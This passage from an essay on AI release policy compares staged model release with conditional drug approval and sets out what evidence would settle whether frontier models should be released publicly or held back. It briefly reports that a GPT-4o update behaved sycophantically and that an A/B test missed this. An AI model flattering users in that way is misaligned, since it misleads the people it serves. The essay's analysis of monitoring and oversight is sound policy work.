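Staged release means giving a model to successively larger groups and checking the results before each expansion. Conditional approval of drugs is similar. European regulators can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease on incomplete evidence, for a year at a time, while it does further studies. America's accelerated approval also allows early sales on condition that the company later confirms the benefit.

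An AI developer could start with monitored internal use, then extend access to a varied group of partners, then to 1% of the public, and then to everyone. Before each expansion, the model would have to complete a set number of monitored tasks, and the developer would have to investigate every serious report. If a particular failure never occurred in three million fully monitored tasks, for example, its rate would be unlikely to exceed about one in a million.

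Releasing a model in stages is most useful for harms that take time to appear. In the earlier example, a behaviour occurs 100 times in 90 days of full public use. If the harm took six months to come to light, the behaviour would have occurred about 200 times by then, but only about twice if the model had been released to 1% of the public. But two cases are also much easier to miss than 200.

Each stage can reveal only what the developer measures, which is why OpenAI's A/B test missed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. Problems may also take longer to find than a model stays in use. Among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, the FDA took its first safety action after a median of 2.2 years, and most AI models would have been replaced by then. A developer would therefore need to carry unresolved questions over to the next model.

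Someone also has to enforce the conditions, as a drug regulator can by refusing to renew an approval. A company that sets its own conditions can drop them. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, although its safety policy did not require it to.

### What would settle the argument

Supporters of public release would have to show that users find serious faults that monitored internal use, use by varied partners and deployment simulation would have missed or found much later. The GPT-4o update is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's testers had already sensed a problem. Supporters would also have to show that the harm done before discovery is small enough to repair, and that developers fix the causes of what users find. The AI Futures Project's argument also requires evidence that companies behave more safely internally when the public can use their best models.

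Supporters of delay would have to show that defenders fix flaws faster than rivals catch up, and that monitors find faults the developer then corrects. They would also have to show that the company does not use the delayed model to build a more dangerous one in the meantime, and that it lets outsiders verify this. Limited release would be a good substitute only if its partners resembled the public much more closely than Glasswing's did and were free to publish bad news.

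Developers could collect much of this evidence now. Whenever users report a serious new fault in Fable 5.2, Anthropic could search its records of internal use and limited release for earlier cases. If it usually found some, better monitoring could have revealed such faults without a public release. If it rarely did, public use would be revealing faults that the other arrangements miss. Anthropic would have to search quickly, because it deletes most business customers' records of these models after 30 days.
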